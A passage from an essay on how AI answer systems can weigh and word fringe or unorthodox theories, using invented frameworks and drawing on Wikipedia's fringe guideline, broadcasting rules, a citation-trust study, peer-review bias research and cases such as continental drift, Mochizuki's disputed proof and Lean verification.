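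The system should group F's papers before weighting them, because otherwise they would outweigh the reviews by 9 to 4.75. The third step has to come before the final ranking, because it may be the only way to get the reviews among the candidates.

For F, the description might read, "This paper has one author, and its evidence is the author's own simulation. A search found no outside test." For H, it might read, "This paper has two authors. An outside laboratory tested one risky prediction, which succeeded. A search found no replication." Both descriptions should report what the search found, since the system may have missed a test.

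The first step is probably the weakest, because F's author could publish under several names. If each name had a weight of 0.3, the author would need 16 names to outweigh five reviews, which is harder than writing thirty papers under one name but still possible with a chatbot. Searching more widely makes each answer slower and more expensive, so a system might run the full sequence only for questions where most of the results share an author or a coined term.

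The weights should also depend on the question. If a user asks what tessic drift means, F's first paper is the best source and should rank first. The discount should apply when the user asks whether tessic drift is real.

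## Editorial rules for fringe claims, applied to AI answers

After a system has weighted its sources, it still has to word its answer. Ranking F's papers low does little good if the answer calls tessic drift "a recently identified effect". Encyclopedia editors and broadcasters face the same problem, and many of their rules fit AI answers well.

### Wikipedia's guideline

Wikipedia has a written guideline on fringe theories. CAPipedia, a wiki on a US government site, hosts an adapted copy that may differ in places from Wikipedia's current page. The copy uses the word "fringe" broadly and sets out a spectrum of fringe ideas, because editors should not describe them all in the same way.

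| Category | Example | How editors may describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoscience | Perpetual motion machines, astrology | They may call it pseudoscience |
| Questionable science | A hypothesis with a substantial following that critics call pseudoscience | They may report the critics' view, but should not adopt the label while academics still reasonably debate the idea |
| Alternative theoretical formulation | Continental drift before plate tectonics | They should not call it pseudoscience, but should explain how it relates to the mainstream view |

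The guideline distinguishes alternative formulations from pseudoscience by what a theory changes and why. An alternative formulation usually adjusts ideas at the frontier of a field or tries to explain strong, puzzling evidence. Pseudoscience tends to change basic laws of nature to allow something its supporters want to believe.

Neither of the invented frameworks fits the spectrum neatly. F resembles pseudoscience by this test, but no independent source has called it that, and under the guideline editors may not apply the label to an idea like F on their own authority. H has passed an outside test, but alternative formulations are supposed to come from within the scientific community, and H came from outsiders. A system would do better to describe the evidence for each framework than to pick a category.

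The guideline's rule on independent sources is stricter. The best sources are outside the theory's own "sourcing ecosystem". Editors should rely mainly on these sources to decide how much space to give each part of a theory, and should leave out any point that none of them discusses. Editors may use proponents' writings to describe the theory, but only if independent sources have noticed those writings and put them in context. Nothing in F's thirty papers meets that condition.

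Wikipedia editors don't always agree on who counts as independent. In May 2016 one editor used the fringe theories talk page to raise a dispute about two chiropractors' books (*Fringe theories/Archive 23*, 2016). One side considered the books independent because general medical publishers had issued them, and the other disagreed because chiropractors had written them. The archived thread contains no reply. Neither the publisher nor the author's profession settles the matter or shows whether the author checked the information separately. The same question applies to the 20 outside citations to F.

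Parity of sources means that editors hold competing sources to comparable standards. An article on a subject with a large peer-reviewed literature should not include a fringe theory based on obscure texts that weren't peer-reviewed. But if a theory's supporters mostly self-publish, reliable criticism of it doesn't need peer review either. This could help with F, because few journals would publish a rebuttal, and the best criticism it ever gets might be a physicist's careful blog post.

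Under the same rule, editors should judge a view's prominence against the whole field, because counting support only among its proponents would be biased. For example, everyone who has published on tessic drift supports it, but almost nobody in physics has published on it.

Attributing a claim to whoever makes it is not enough. The guideline's example is a Bigfoot group's announcement that there is now "scientific proof" of a giant primate in North America. Even an accurate, attributed quotation could mislead readers in a section on scientific evaluation, so editors may leave it out. A chatbot could mislead readers in the same way if it quoted the title "Experimental Evidence for Tessic Drift" without explaining that the experiment was a simulation.

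Attribution can also make a well-supported view look weaker than it is. If an article attributes a settled fact to one scientist, the fact looks like that scientist's opinion. If it names the only two people who have criticised an obscure theory, readers may assume that everyone else accepts the theory.

Finally, the guideline separates notability from acceptance. An idea is notable if enough independent sources discuss it to support an article, whether or not experts believe it. Claims that the Moon landings were fake have their own article because books, television programmes and NASA have discussed them at length. Theories that John Wilkes Booth escaped after killing Abraham Lincoln get only a passage in the article on Booth. Bixonimania, an invented disease, has also become notable. A system that counts mentions therefore measures an idea's notability, which is weak evidence that experts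 accept it.

### Neither accepted nor rejected

The most useful rule for F covers ideas that nobody outside has examined. Under CAPipedia's fringe theories guideline, if reliable sources do not report an idea's standing, editors should assume that it has received no consideration or acceptance. They should not present it as accepted, or as rejected, since a lack of consideration does not imply rejection.

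"Scientists reject this" means that scientists evaluated a theory and rejected it, which never happened with F. "I found no evaluation by anyone outside the project" describes the result of a search, which is the only information the system has about F's standing. F's author could discredit the first sentence by asking which scientists had rejected the theory, and a user who saw the exchange might then distrust the rest of the answer. The second sentence would also have been accurate for H before the outside laboratory ran its test.

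The second sentence is only as reliable as the search behind it, so the system should not use it after searching only for "tessic drift". It should also be careful with true statements that make F seem more credible than it is. For example, scientists have not refuted F, but only because they have not examined it.

The table matches some possible search results with suitable wording.

| What the search found | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
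|---|---|---|
| No outsider has discussed the theory | "I found no evaluation by anyone outside the project." | "Scientists reject this theory." |
| Published measurements conflict with the theory but never mention it | "The theory predicts a change in speed that published measurements do not show." | "Physicists have examined the theory and refuted it." |
| Two outside groups tested a prediction, and it failed | "Two groups tested this prediction and did not find the effect." | "No serious scientist believes this." |
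| One outside laboratory tested a prediction, and it succeeded | "An outside laboratory tested one prediction, which succeeded. I found no replication." | "Experiments have confirmed the theory." |

F belongs in the first two rows, so an answer about it may need both sentences. H belongs in the last row.

### Due weight at the BBC

False balance is the mistake of presenting two views as equals when the evidence strongly favours one. The BBC calls this false equivalence in the 2025 edition of its *Impartiality* rules and tells programme-makers to avoid it. Under these rules, views with less support or weaker evidence do not need similar prominence, and impartiality does not prevent the BBC from making judgments based on evidence.

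An older edition of the BBC's *Impartiality* rules, archived in 2011, called the same idea "due weight". It also warned programme-makers to take care over what they omit, because leaving out an important perspective could damage the BBC's reputation for impartiality.

Ofcom's *Due Impartiality and Due Accuracy and Undue Prominence of Views and Opinions*, part of the UK broadcasting regulator's code, defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. The same reasoning works for AI answers. F has no standing in independent sources, so a general answer about particle speeds should not mention it. If the user asks what F is, most of the answer has to be about F, and due weight then affects the wording and context more than the length.

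A chatbot can easily produce false balance with a stock sentence such as "Some physicists support tessic drift, while others remain sceptical." Both groups of physicists are made up. F has one author, a few people who cite it, and no known critics.

### Google's instructions to its raters

Google hires people to judge its search results. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) puts their number at about 16,000. Google uses their scores to test and train its ranking systems, but no single score moves a page up or down. The raters' manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), explains how to judge an unfamiliar source.

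Raters should be sceptical of what a website claims about itself and look for what other people have written about it. The manual suggests a search such as [ibm -site:ibm.com], which finds pages about IBM outside its own site. For F, excluding the repository would also remove every other researcher's work there and leave in any copies F's author had posted elsewhere. Excluding the author's name would work better, though it would also remove criticism that mentions the author.

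When raters find nothing about the reputation of a small website or an ordinary person, they should count this as neither good nor bad. They then pay more attention to the page itself, especially if the topic could affect someone's health, money or safety. But raters should consider a claim "unsubstantiated" if it seems wildly improbable and independent, trustworthy sources cannot verify it. The word suits tessic drift because it describes the lack of support without implying that anyone has investigated.

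Google's manual is less helpful on citations, which it lists with degrees, peer validation and expert co-authors as possible signs of a professional author's good reputation. A rater in a hurry could credit F with 380 citations without noticing that 360 of them come from F.

Raters also score each result against a particular search, so the same page can be poor for one query and excellent for another. Misleading or untrustworthy pages fail if the user is clearly not looking for them. The discount on F should also depend on the question.

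### Where the rules stop working

An encyclopedia can decline to cover a subject. Wikipedia would have no article on F and would not mention F in its physics articles. CAPipedia's fringe theories guideline gives a similar example, the theory of autodynamics. The article on special relativity should not mention autodynamics, because no reliable source on relativity does, even though the article on autodynamics discusses special relativity.

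An assistant can follow this one-way rule when the question is general, but not when someone asks, "What is tessic drift?", because refusing to answer would leave the user with F's papers as the only account. The assistant therefore has to relax the rule that excludes points without independent coverage, but only to describe F. It can cite F's papers for what F claims, but it still needs other sources for F's standing.

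Wikipedia's editors also have time to debate what counts as fringe. In October 2016, an editor proposed a narrower definition on the fringe theories talk page. Over the next four days, eight editors opposed the change and two supported it, including the proposer. Their reasons are still public, and anyone can raise the question again. An assistant makes a similar decision in seconds, and the next user may get a different one. Correcting the assistant usually helps only the person in that chat, while correcting a Wikipedia article helps every later reader.

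Developers can address some disputes in advance by publishing the rules their assistants follow. The assistant can also tell users what it searched for, so that they can notice gaps in the search. For example, "I searched for 'tessic drift' and for early particle arrivals" gives a user more to check than "there is no evidence".

Another difference is that Wikipedia does not allow editors to publish original analysis, even to debunk a theory. If no published source compares F with the established measurements, an editor cannot make the comparison in an article. An assistant often has to, because the user wants an answer and nobody else has worked it out. Current models are also good enough at mathematics to check many of F's derivations. The assistant should say which conclusions are its own, so that the user does not mistake them for physicists' findings.

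### Four questions about F

Suppose F proposes tessic drift to explain why some detectors record particles arriving slightly too early, a minor puzzle that physicists generally blame on timing errors in the electronics. The right sources and wording depend on what the user asks.

If the question is "Why do some detectors record particles too early?", independent reviews and experiments should support every sentence about the cause. The answer should leave F out and cite none of its papers, even if they rank well. A sample sentence would be "Physicists generally attribute the early arrivals to timing errors in the detectors' electronics." If F were a serious rival explanation, independent reviews would probably discuss it, and then it would belong in the answer.

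Answering "What does F say?" requires F's own papers. Each sentence that relies on them should make clear that it is reporting a proposal, as in "F's author proposes that particles speed up briefly inside some detectors, an effect the author calls tessic drift." "Proposes" is accurate, while "discovered" and "showed" would assume that the effect exists. If the papers describe the effect as confirmed, the answer should explain that the confirmation was the author's own simulation. The answer should also include a sentence on F's standing, which must be based on the search.

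Someone who asks "Is F right?" wants a judgment, not a list of viewpoints. The answer could be "Probably not, because F predicts a change in speed that published measurements do not show, and I found no evaluation by anyone outside the project." F's papers are the source for the prediction, the reviews for the measurements, and the system's search record for the failure to find an outside evaluation. "Probably not" is the assistant's own conclusion, so it should not carry a citation.

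The reasons matter more than the verdict in this answer. If the relevant measurements did not exist, the assistant would have less reason to doubt F, and it should say that F is untested and that most untested theories of this kind turn out to be wrong. For H, it should mention the successful prediction before the authors or where they published.

The fourth question comes from F's author, who uploads the papers and asks, "What do you think of my theory?" The author needs an assessment of the argument, because they already know what F says and would gain little from hearing that nobody has evaluated it. The assistant can cite the uploaded papers for what the theory assumes and predicts, and the field's literature for what others have measured. It can rely on its own checking for whether one equation follows from another, if it shows the steps.

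A useful reply might include this sentence: "The derivation in paper 12 follows from your axioms, but those axioms predict a speed-up that published measurements rule out." The assistant should then suggest what could change this assessment, such as a flaw in those measurements or a new prediction that an outside laboratory could test. It should not treat the number of papers or their consistency as progress. An author used to a chatbot's praise may find this reply harsh, but it takes the theory seriously enough to identify where it fails.

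An assistant often can't tell whether the person asking it to assess some documents also wrote them. It should weigh the evidence the same way in either case, though it may adjust its tone.

### What a link does to trust

Even careful wording may not be enough if a link makes F look well supported. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues asked 303 people in March 2024 to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Citations appeared as small numbers that showed the web address when the mouse was held over them.

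For some participants, the citations came from a web search on the text of the answer. For others, they were random links that the search had returned for earlier participants' questions.

| Citations | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

Both groups with citations trusted the answers more than the group without. The difference between one citation and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but that this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. By these estimates, random citations still raised trust by about 0.13 points.

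Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that relevant-looking citations do. The gain of 0.13 is small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of more than 2. Their direct comparison of random citations with no citations covered only the answers that readers had checked, and it found no significant difference.

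Participants held the mouse over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%. They trusted the answers they checked less than the others, but this does not show that checking lowered their trust, since they may have checked because they already had doubts.

Links to F would look like the relevant citations in this experiment. Searching the text of an answer about tessic drift would return F's papers, just as the researchers' search returned pages that matched the chatbot's answers. Checking the links would not help much either. A reader could see that a random link had nothing to do with the question, but would find that a link to F had the address of a research repository.

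Limiting the number of links to F would probably not solve the problem, since one citation raised trust almost as much as five. More links might at least prompt more checking. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people checked at least one, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one.

Removing every link to F has drawbacks too, because the user could not verify the assistant's description of the theory and F's author could fairly complain about an account with no source. A reasonable compromise is to link to F only from sentences about what F claims, and to describe the source in the same sentence, for example as "the author's own paper". The answer should also link to the measurements that conflict with F, so that the criticism is at least as easy to check as the description of F. Answers to general questions about the phenomenon need no link to F.

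Nobody in the experiment saw a label of this kind, so it is unclear how much one would reduce the undeserved trust. Participants also rated the whole answer, not the linked source. Links might therefore also add credibility to an answer that says nobody has evaluated F. A good follow-up would show people the same answer about F with no link, a plain link and a labelled link, then ask how likely it is that tessic drift exists.

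### Whether the rules hand judgment to the mainstream

Some Wikipedia editors object that the guideline favours whatever most experts currently believe. In the 2016 debate on Wikipedia's fringe theories talk page, an editor called SageRad argued that "mainstream" means widely believed, not necessarily correct, and that a broad definition of fringe would lead Wikipedia to treat mainstream views as valid and all others as fringe. SageRad thought Wikipedia should just reflect reliable sources.

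An editor called Alexbrn replied that this would not work without mainstream sources to provide context. Many sources reliably report what believers in ghosts or alien abductions say, but an encyclopedia that relied on them alone would become a "miscellany of arcana". Another editor, Capeo, pointed out that disagreement does not make an idea fringe. Scientists have several competing explanations for why zebras have stripes, and none of them is fringe if it rests on well-established evidence. A theory usually becomes fringe when its supporters offer no evidence or ignore the evidence against it.

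The best defence of the rules is that they deal with a theory's standing, not whether it is true. The statement "I found no evaluation by anyone outside the project" could be accurate even if tessic drift were real. CAPipedia's fringe theories guideline acknowledges that the mainstream can be wrong and that some rejected ideas are later accepted. It asks editors to describe the current state of knowledge without predicting what will change, and to update an article when an idea's status changes.

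This defence works for most, but not all, of the wording rules. Somebody has to decide which sources are reliable, and they usually follow the judgment of established institutions. Calling a theory "pseudoscience" is also a judgment, as is calling it "obviously bogus", the guideline's phrase for ideas that can be labelled pseudoscience without further justification. Readers may take "no one outside has evaluated this" as a polite way of saying "false". An assistant that reports only F's standing also fails to answer a user who asks whether F is right.

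An answer can reduce the mainstream's influence by reporting a theory's standing separately from the evidence. Standing depends on what experts have said about the theory, while the evidence includes tests that most of them may not have noticed yet. For F, standing and evidence agree. For H, an answer that reported only standing would mention two outsiders, eight preprints and little support in the field, but omit that a laboratory tested their prediction and found that it held.

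## The risk of suppressing sound unorthodox work

A system that leaves F out of its answers may also leave out H, because both have an unfamiliar vocabulary, few outside readers and mostly unreviewed papers. A framework is sound here if its main claims would hold up under a competent outside check, and empty otherwise. A system can make two errors: presenting an empty framework as credible, or leaving out a sound one. People notice the first error more easily. Reporters wrote many articles about chatbots that presented bixonimania as real, but nobody complains that a system left out a good theory they have never heard of. Developers who mainly respond to complaints will therefore tend to make their systems too strict.

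### A separate threshold for each kind of statement

Let p be the probability that a framework is sound. Suppose that including it in an answer gains V if it is sound and costs C if it is empty, compared with leaving it out. The expected gain is

pV − (1 − p)C

which is positive when

p > C / (C + V)

C and V depend on how the answer is worded. An attributed mention, such as "two researchers from outside the field have proposed an explanation", does little harm if the theory is empty, but it may be a reader's only way of finding a sound one. With C = 1 and V = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

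Compared with an attributed mention, stating the theory as fact gives the reader only a little more confidence if the theory is sound, but badly misleads them if it is empty. With an added harm of C = 9 and an added benefit of V = 1, the threshold for stating it as fact is 90%.

The table applies these invented values to the earlier likelihood-ratio example, in which both frameworks started at 1 in 1,000.

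| Framework | Probability that it is sound | Gain from an attributed mention over silence | Gain from stating it as fact over a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, consistent but untested | 0.12% | −0.97 | −8.99 |
| H, after one successful risky prediction | 8.3% | +0.74 | −8.17 |
| H, after a second success in another laboratory | 89% | +17.7 | −0.10 |

The same score can therefore rule out a flat statement about H and still justify mentioning it. A single reliability cutoff for all purposes would get one of these decisions wrong.

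The result for H depends on the values chosen. If a sound mention were worth 5 instead of 20, the threshold would be 17% and the system would leave H out. On a medical question, where someone might act on an empty theory and get hurt, C could be 20 even for a mention, which gives a threshold of 50%. A developer can't determine by experiment what these harms and benefits are worth, but writing the numbers down gives other people something specific to dispute.

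The 5% threshold applies to theories the user did not ask about. If the user asks what tessic drift means, only the 90% threshold for calling it real applies.

### Why a detector can be 99% right and still do damage

Imagine 10,000 frameworks, of which 100 are sound. A detector flags 90% of the empty ones and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
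| Sound | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The detector flags 10% of the 100 sound frameworks. This number is more useful than the share of its 8,920 flags that are right, which is 99.9%. A detector that flagged everything would be right 99% of the time and would suppress all 100 sound frameworks.

The detector is still worth having. Only 1% of all the frameworks are sound, but 8.3% of the unflagged ones are, which is enough to justify a mention but far too low for a flat statement. Using the values for a mention, showing all 10,000 would lose 7,900 (100 × 20 − 9,900), while showing only the unflagged ones would gain 810 (90 × 20 − 990). Recovering the ten sound frameworks that were flagged would add another 200.

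Specialists looking for those ten in the flagged pile would read 892 frameworks for each sound one. A second detector with the same error rates could help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would clear 9 of the 10 sound frameworks along with 891 empty ones, so specialists who read only the cleared frameworks would find one sound framework in every 100. But if both detectors react to coined terms and unknown authors, the second will probably flag the same ten again.

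The base rate can also change while the detector stays the same. Peter Woit, a Columbia mathematician and critic of string theory, counts new papers in arXiv's section for theoretical high-energy physics. In *HEP-TH and AI*, Woit (2026) found that submissions were about a third higher than in earlier years, and that August's were 49% higher than the previous August's. From a quick look at the August papers, he saw no sign that they were getting better or more interesting.

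Most of those papers are not fringe theories, but the same tools make fringe theories easier to produce too. If the number of empty frameworks triples to 29,700 while the number of sound ones stays at 100, the detector passes 2,970 empty frameworks and the same 90 sound ones. Only 2.9% of what it passes is then sound, which is below the 5% threshold. A system that relied on the detector alone would stop mentioning any of the 90 sound frameworks, even though they had not changed. To keep them, it would need evidence about each framework individually, such as whether anyone has tested it.

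### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

Signals such as place of publication come from human judgments, which may be harsher on unorthodox work. The 2022 review *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* lists novelty among the known sources of bias in peer review. Very novel research can have trouble getting accepted and may end up in a less prestigious journal than it deserves.

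Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment on grant proposals. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned evaluators to proposals at a research university, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. So did proposals close to an evaluator's own speciality, perhaps because specialists see more of the weaknesses. Random assignment means the result doesn't depend on which evaluators chose to read which proposals.

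*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) offers two explanations for this kind of bias. Reviewers may focus on a project's feasibility and risks, or they may misunderstand ideas outside their own knowledge. The paper also suggests that novel proposals do worst when they come from researchers with little academic standing, which describes H's authors.

*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined research articles from 2001 and measured novelty by whether a paper cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with lower impact factors than expected. They were less likely to be among the most cited in their first few years, but more likely to reach the top 1% by citations in the long run. A system that judged papers by venue and early citations would have undervalued them.

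Novel work is not necessarily unorthodox, however, and an older experiment comes closer to H's problem. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney asked 75 journal reviewers to assess manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. Reviewers were much harsher on manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical views, a difference that the quality of the work could not explain.

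Such a bias makes rejection weaker evidence against an unorthodox paper. In the earlier example, a journal accepted 40% of sound papers and 5% of unsound ones, so a rejection had a likelihood ratio of 60/95, or 0.63. If the same journal accepted only 15% of papers that were sound but unorthodox, a rejection would have a ratio of 85/95, or 0.89, and would hardly count against the paper. A system should therefore give less weight to the lack of publication in a good journal when it judges an unorthodox theory than when it judges an ordinary paper.

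Researchers have studied this less in AI reviewers. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, found that GPT-4 commented on novelty about a tenth as often as human reviewers. That is inattention to novelty rather than hostility to it, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Developers could run Mahoney's experiment on a current model by giving it pairs of papers with the same method, one reporting the expected result and the other an unexpected one.

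A model can also count the same objection twice. If it rates H as implausible, that is probably because its training data contained the mainstream literature. The reviews it retrieves come from that same literature, so they largely repeat the objection rather than add a second one.

### What the signals would have made of continental drift

Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912 and died in 1930. The table shows roughly what an automated system would have found that year.

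| Signal | What a system would have found | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Author's training | A meteorologist writing about geology | Misleading |
| Expert opinion | Most geologists opposed the theory | Misleading |
| Mechanism | The forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move continents | Right about the forces, misleading about the movement |
| Measurements | Readings of longitude seemed to show Greenland moving by metres a year | Supported a true theory with bad data |
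| Source of the evidence | Fossils and rocks that other people had collected | Helpful |
| Outside checks | The South African geologist Alexander du Toit had compared rocks in Africa and South America and found that they matched | Helpful |

Reputation was a poor guide to continental drift, but the questions about independence worked fairly well. Wegener drew on evidence that other people had produced, and du Toit went to look for himself. F would fail both tests. Wegener's measurements of Greenland's drift were far too high, since it moves by about two centimetres a year, and that error is a reason not to rely on any single test.

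By the thresholds above, a system in 1930 should have mentioned continental drift, attributed it to Wegener, and reported the objection about forces. It should not have stated as fact that continents move, because the evidence that later confirmed the theory did not yet exist.

Where an idea is published can depend a lot on luck. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews published the idea that new seafloor spreads out from mid-ocean ridges and records reversals of the Earth's magnetic field in matching stripes on either side. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had reached the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper that year. A system that scored ideas by venue would have scored Morley's version differently from Vine and Matthews's, even though the idea was the same.

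Proponents of fringe theories often cite examples like these, pointing out that experts once laughed at Wegener. But stories about vindicated outsiders show only that experts sometimes reject sound theories, and the system needs an estimate of how many rejected theories are sound. In the example of 10,000 frameworks, the detector wrongly flagged ten. History books would eventually include those ten and leave out the 8,910 it flagged correctly.

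A person who has been right against the majority can still be wrong the next time. The Australian geologist Samuel Warren Carey defended continental drift when most of his colleagues rejected it. He then spent decades arguing that the continents had separated because the Earth was expanding, an idea that later measurements ruled out.

### Mochizuki's disputed proof

Inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) is a hard case because it resembles F in nearly every superficial way, but its author, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University, is a respected mathematician. He posted the theory in four long papers in 2012. It has a large vocabulary of its own, and few people outside his circle claim to understand the whole theory.

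Mochizuki says IUT proves the abc conjecture, a major problem in number theory. The conjecture is roughly that when whole numbers a, b and c share no factors and satisfy a + b = c, c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the product is 30 and c is only slightly larger.

The papers appeared in 2021 in the journal of Mochizuki's own institute. He was its chief editor, although other editors handled his papers. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, specialists in related fields, had visited him in Kyoto and reported in 2018 that the proof broke down at a step called Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory.

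Since then, a group called Project LANA has been trying to write the argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) gives the group's position as of July 2026. Many members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. The original papers treat two calculations as obviously equivalent without clearly explaining why. LANA has suspended judgment, because the argument could have a real gap or the group could be failing to understand it.

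Outsiders disagree about what LANA's report means. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, gave what he called a non-expert opinion that LANA had found a precise gap where Scholze and Stix had said it was, and that the journal's refereeing had failed. A reader of his blog replied with passages from the report in which LANA rejects part of the Scholze–Stix argument and says that the contradiction Scholze and Stix described does not by itself defeat Mochizuki's strategy. But LANA's own reading of the proof requires a different compatibility between two quantities, and the group has no proof of that either.

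Mochizuki is working on a Lean version himself. In his April 2026 progress report, *On the Formalization of IUT*, he describes the code for the disputed step as "skeletal" and presents Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification.

A system that treated IUT like F would wrongly report that it found no outside evaluation. Independent experts have spent years on IUT, but their work has not produced an accepted proof. Counting recent papers would also mislead. Woit reports that the experts he used to consult told him long ago that they would no longer engage with the subject, so a search limited to the last few years could return mostly supporters.

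A suitable sentence would be "Mochizuki published a claimed proof in 2021, but other mathematicians dispute one step, and a project to check it by computer had not reached a verdict as of July 2026." This gives IUT the attributed mention it clearly deserves without stating that IUT proves the abc conjecture. A proof of the conjecture by another route would show that Mochizuki's conclusion was true, but not that his argument worked.

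### A composer's paper on general relativity

The second hard case is the opposite of the first, because the physics is ordinary but the author has no credentials. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* (2026) profiles Brandon Yates, who writes music for an animated series and taught himself general relativity. After watching lectures by the physicist Eric Poisson, Yates built a computer algebra program to study how two regions of spacetime can join along a thin shell. He found a result that he thought was new and submitted it to a physics journal. The reviewers asked only for changes in presentation, and the paper appeared on 20 June 2026.

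The next day, a physicist who would not give his full name complained to the journal that a musician with no scientific education had probably generated such a technical paper with AI. The passages Retraction Watch quotes from the complaint do not identify an error. Yates said that AI had helped with phrasing, typesetting and a script to verify the results, and that exact symbolic calculations supported the mathematics. An editor called his lack of background "clearly suspicious", but the journal found no evidence of improper AI use and stopped investigating.

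Poisson read the paper and saw no sign of major AI involvement. He called it a fairly simple exercise "with no particular interest nor novelty", but found nothing objectionable in it.

The editor's suspicion had some basis, since people without training may write many more empty papers than sound ones. But a person's background matters less once someone has examined the work. Suppose that 5% of such papers by outsiders and 70% of those by professionals are sound, and that a competent reader is 19 times as likely to report favourably on a sound paper as on an unsound one. After one favourable report, the outsider's paper has a 50% chance of being sound and the professional's has 98%. After a second independent favourable report, the figures are 95% and 99.9%, so the gap has narrowed from 65 percentage points to 5.

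A system that marked down authors without credentials would have made the same mistake about Yates as the complainant did, while one that rewarded credentials would have put too much faith in Mochizuki's proof, which many experts reject. Two cases cannot show how often credentials mislead, but they illustrate why credentials should count for little once people have examined the work itself.

Yates's paper also shows why soundness alone doesn't justify including a paper in an answer. If Poisson is right that the result is routine, V is small, and a general answer about relativity can omit the paper without suppressing anything. Omitting H from an answer to a question that its tested prediction addresses would lose much more.

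### Checks that ignore reputation

Some checks give the same result whoever wrote the work, which makes them especially valuable to outsiders. The strictest is a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, but in 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

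Kevin Buzzard's *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) shows how this can work. In July, a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page counterexample that an AI model had found. Buzzard refused to read informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file, which he checked in less than five minutes. He did not have to decide whether to trust the model, nor would he have had to trust an unknown human author.

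A Lean file still needs some human checking. *Did you prove it?*, a guide from the Lean community, lists several conditions, including that the project compiles without errors, the build covers the file with the main theorem, and the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. A file can also state a theorem with a placeholder instead of a proof. Hunt (2026) reports in *Levent Alpöge* that the number theory results this mathematician announced came with 41 such files.

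Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the term "specification risk" for the danger that it doesn't. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. It writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful claim, though it would reject any attempted proof.

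In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to Xena, about 290 results came with Lean code, but in around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena has no reason to think the proofs would fail the remaining tests. But a search system that treated "comes with Lean code" as "the main result is proved" would be wrong about those 38.

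Checking can also require expensive equipment. The Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. H's authors may not know anyone with such a machine.

F's author could now ask an AI model to formalise the whole framework and attach the code to all thirty papers. The code might compile even if F's assumptions contradicted one another, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. It would also help to ask for a formal example that satisfies all the assumptions at once. Even then, the assumptions might not describe any real particle.

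In serious physics too, researchers have to decide whether an approach is worth pursuing, even if every step of a proof is correct. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit (2026) discusses a 123-page preprint by the physicist Nathaniel Craig, who used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to extend a method for simulating certain particles on a grid. Astra wrote much of the proof and ran tests, including checks in Lean. Woit had not followed the technical details, but he considered the result a modest advance on an approach that physicists had largely abandoned, and he did not expect it to make practical calculations possible.

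Released data and code also help outsiders evaluate unorthodox work. If the laboratory that tested H publishes its raw measurements, anyone can look for a mistake in the analysis, although they cannot rule out a faulty instrument. F's code is less useful because the author programmed tessic drift into the simulation, so anyone who runs it will see the drift.

A risky prediction is the best check for most physical theories, provided its author publishes the expected number, the acceptable margin and the date before anyone makes the measurement. A system can verify all three from dated documents without knowing who the author is.

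### When hidden work stays hidden

Each of these checks needs somebody willing to carry it out, and people can only test a theory they have heard of. If more researchers find papers through AI systems, a system that hides untested theories could help keep them untested. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but some invented numbers show how it could work.

Suppose a sound theory has a 10% chance each year of attracting an outside test if AI answers mention it, and a 1% chance if they do not. After ten years, about 65% of the mentioned theories will have had a test, compared with about 10% of the hidden ones. A system that rechecked the hidden theories would find that most still had no outside support, and might conclude that it had been right to hide them.

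A search system that hides a theory and then counts the lack of tests against it is treating its own effect as evidence. A sound theory has a 35% chance of going ten years without a test if it is visible and a 90% chance if it is hidden, so a lack of tests is evidence against a visible theory but very weak evidence against a hidden one. A system should therefore give less weight to missing tests when it has helped to hide the theory.

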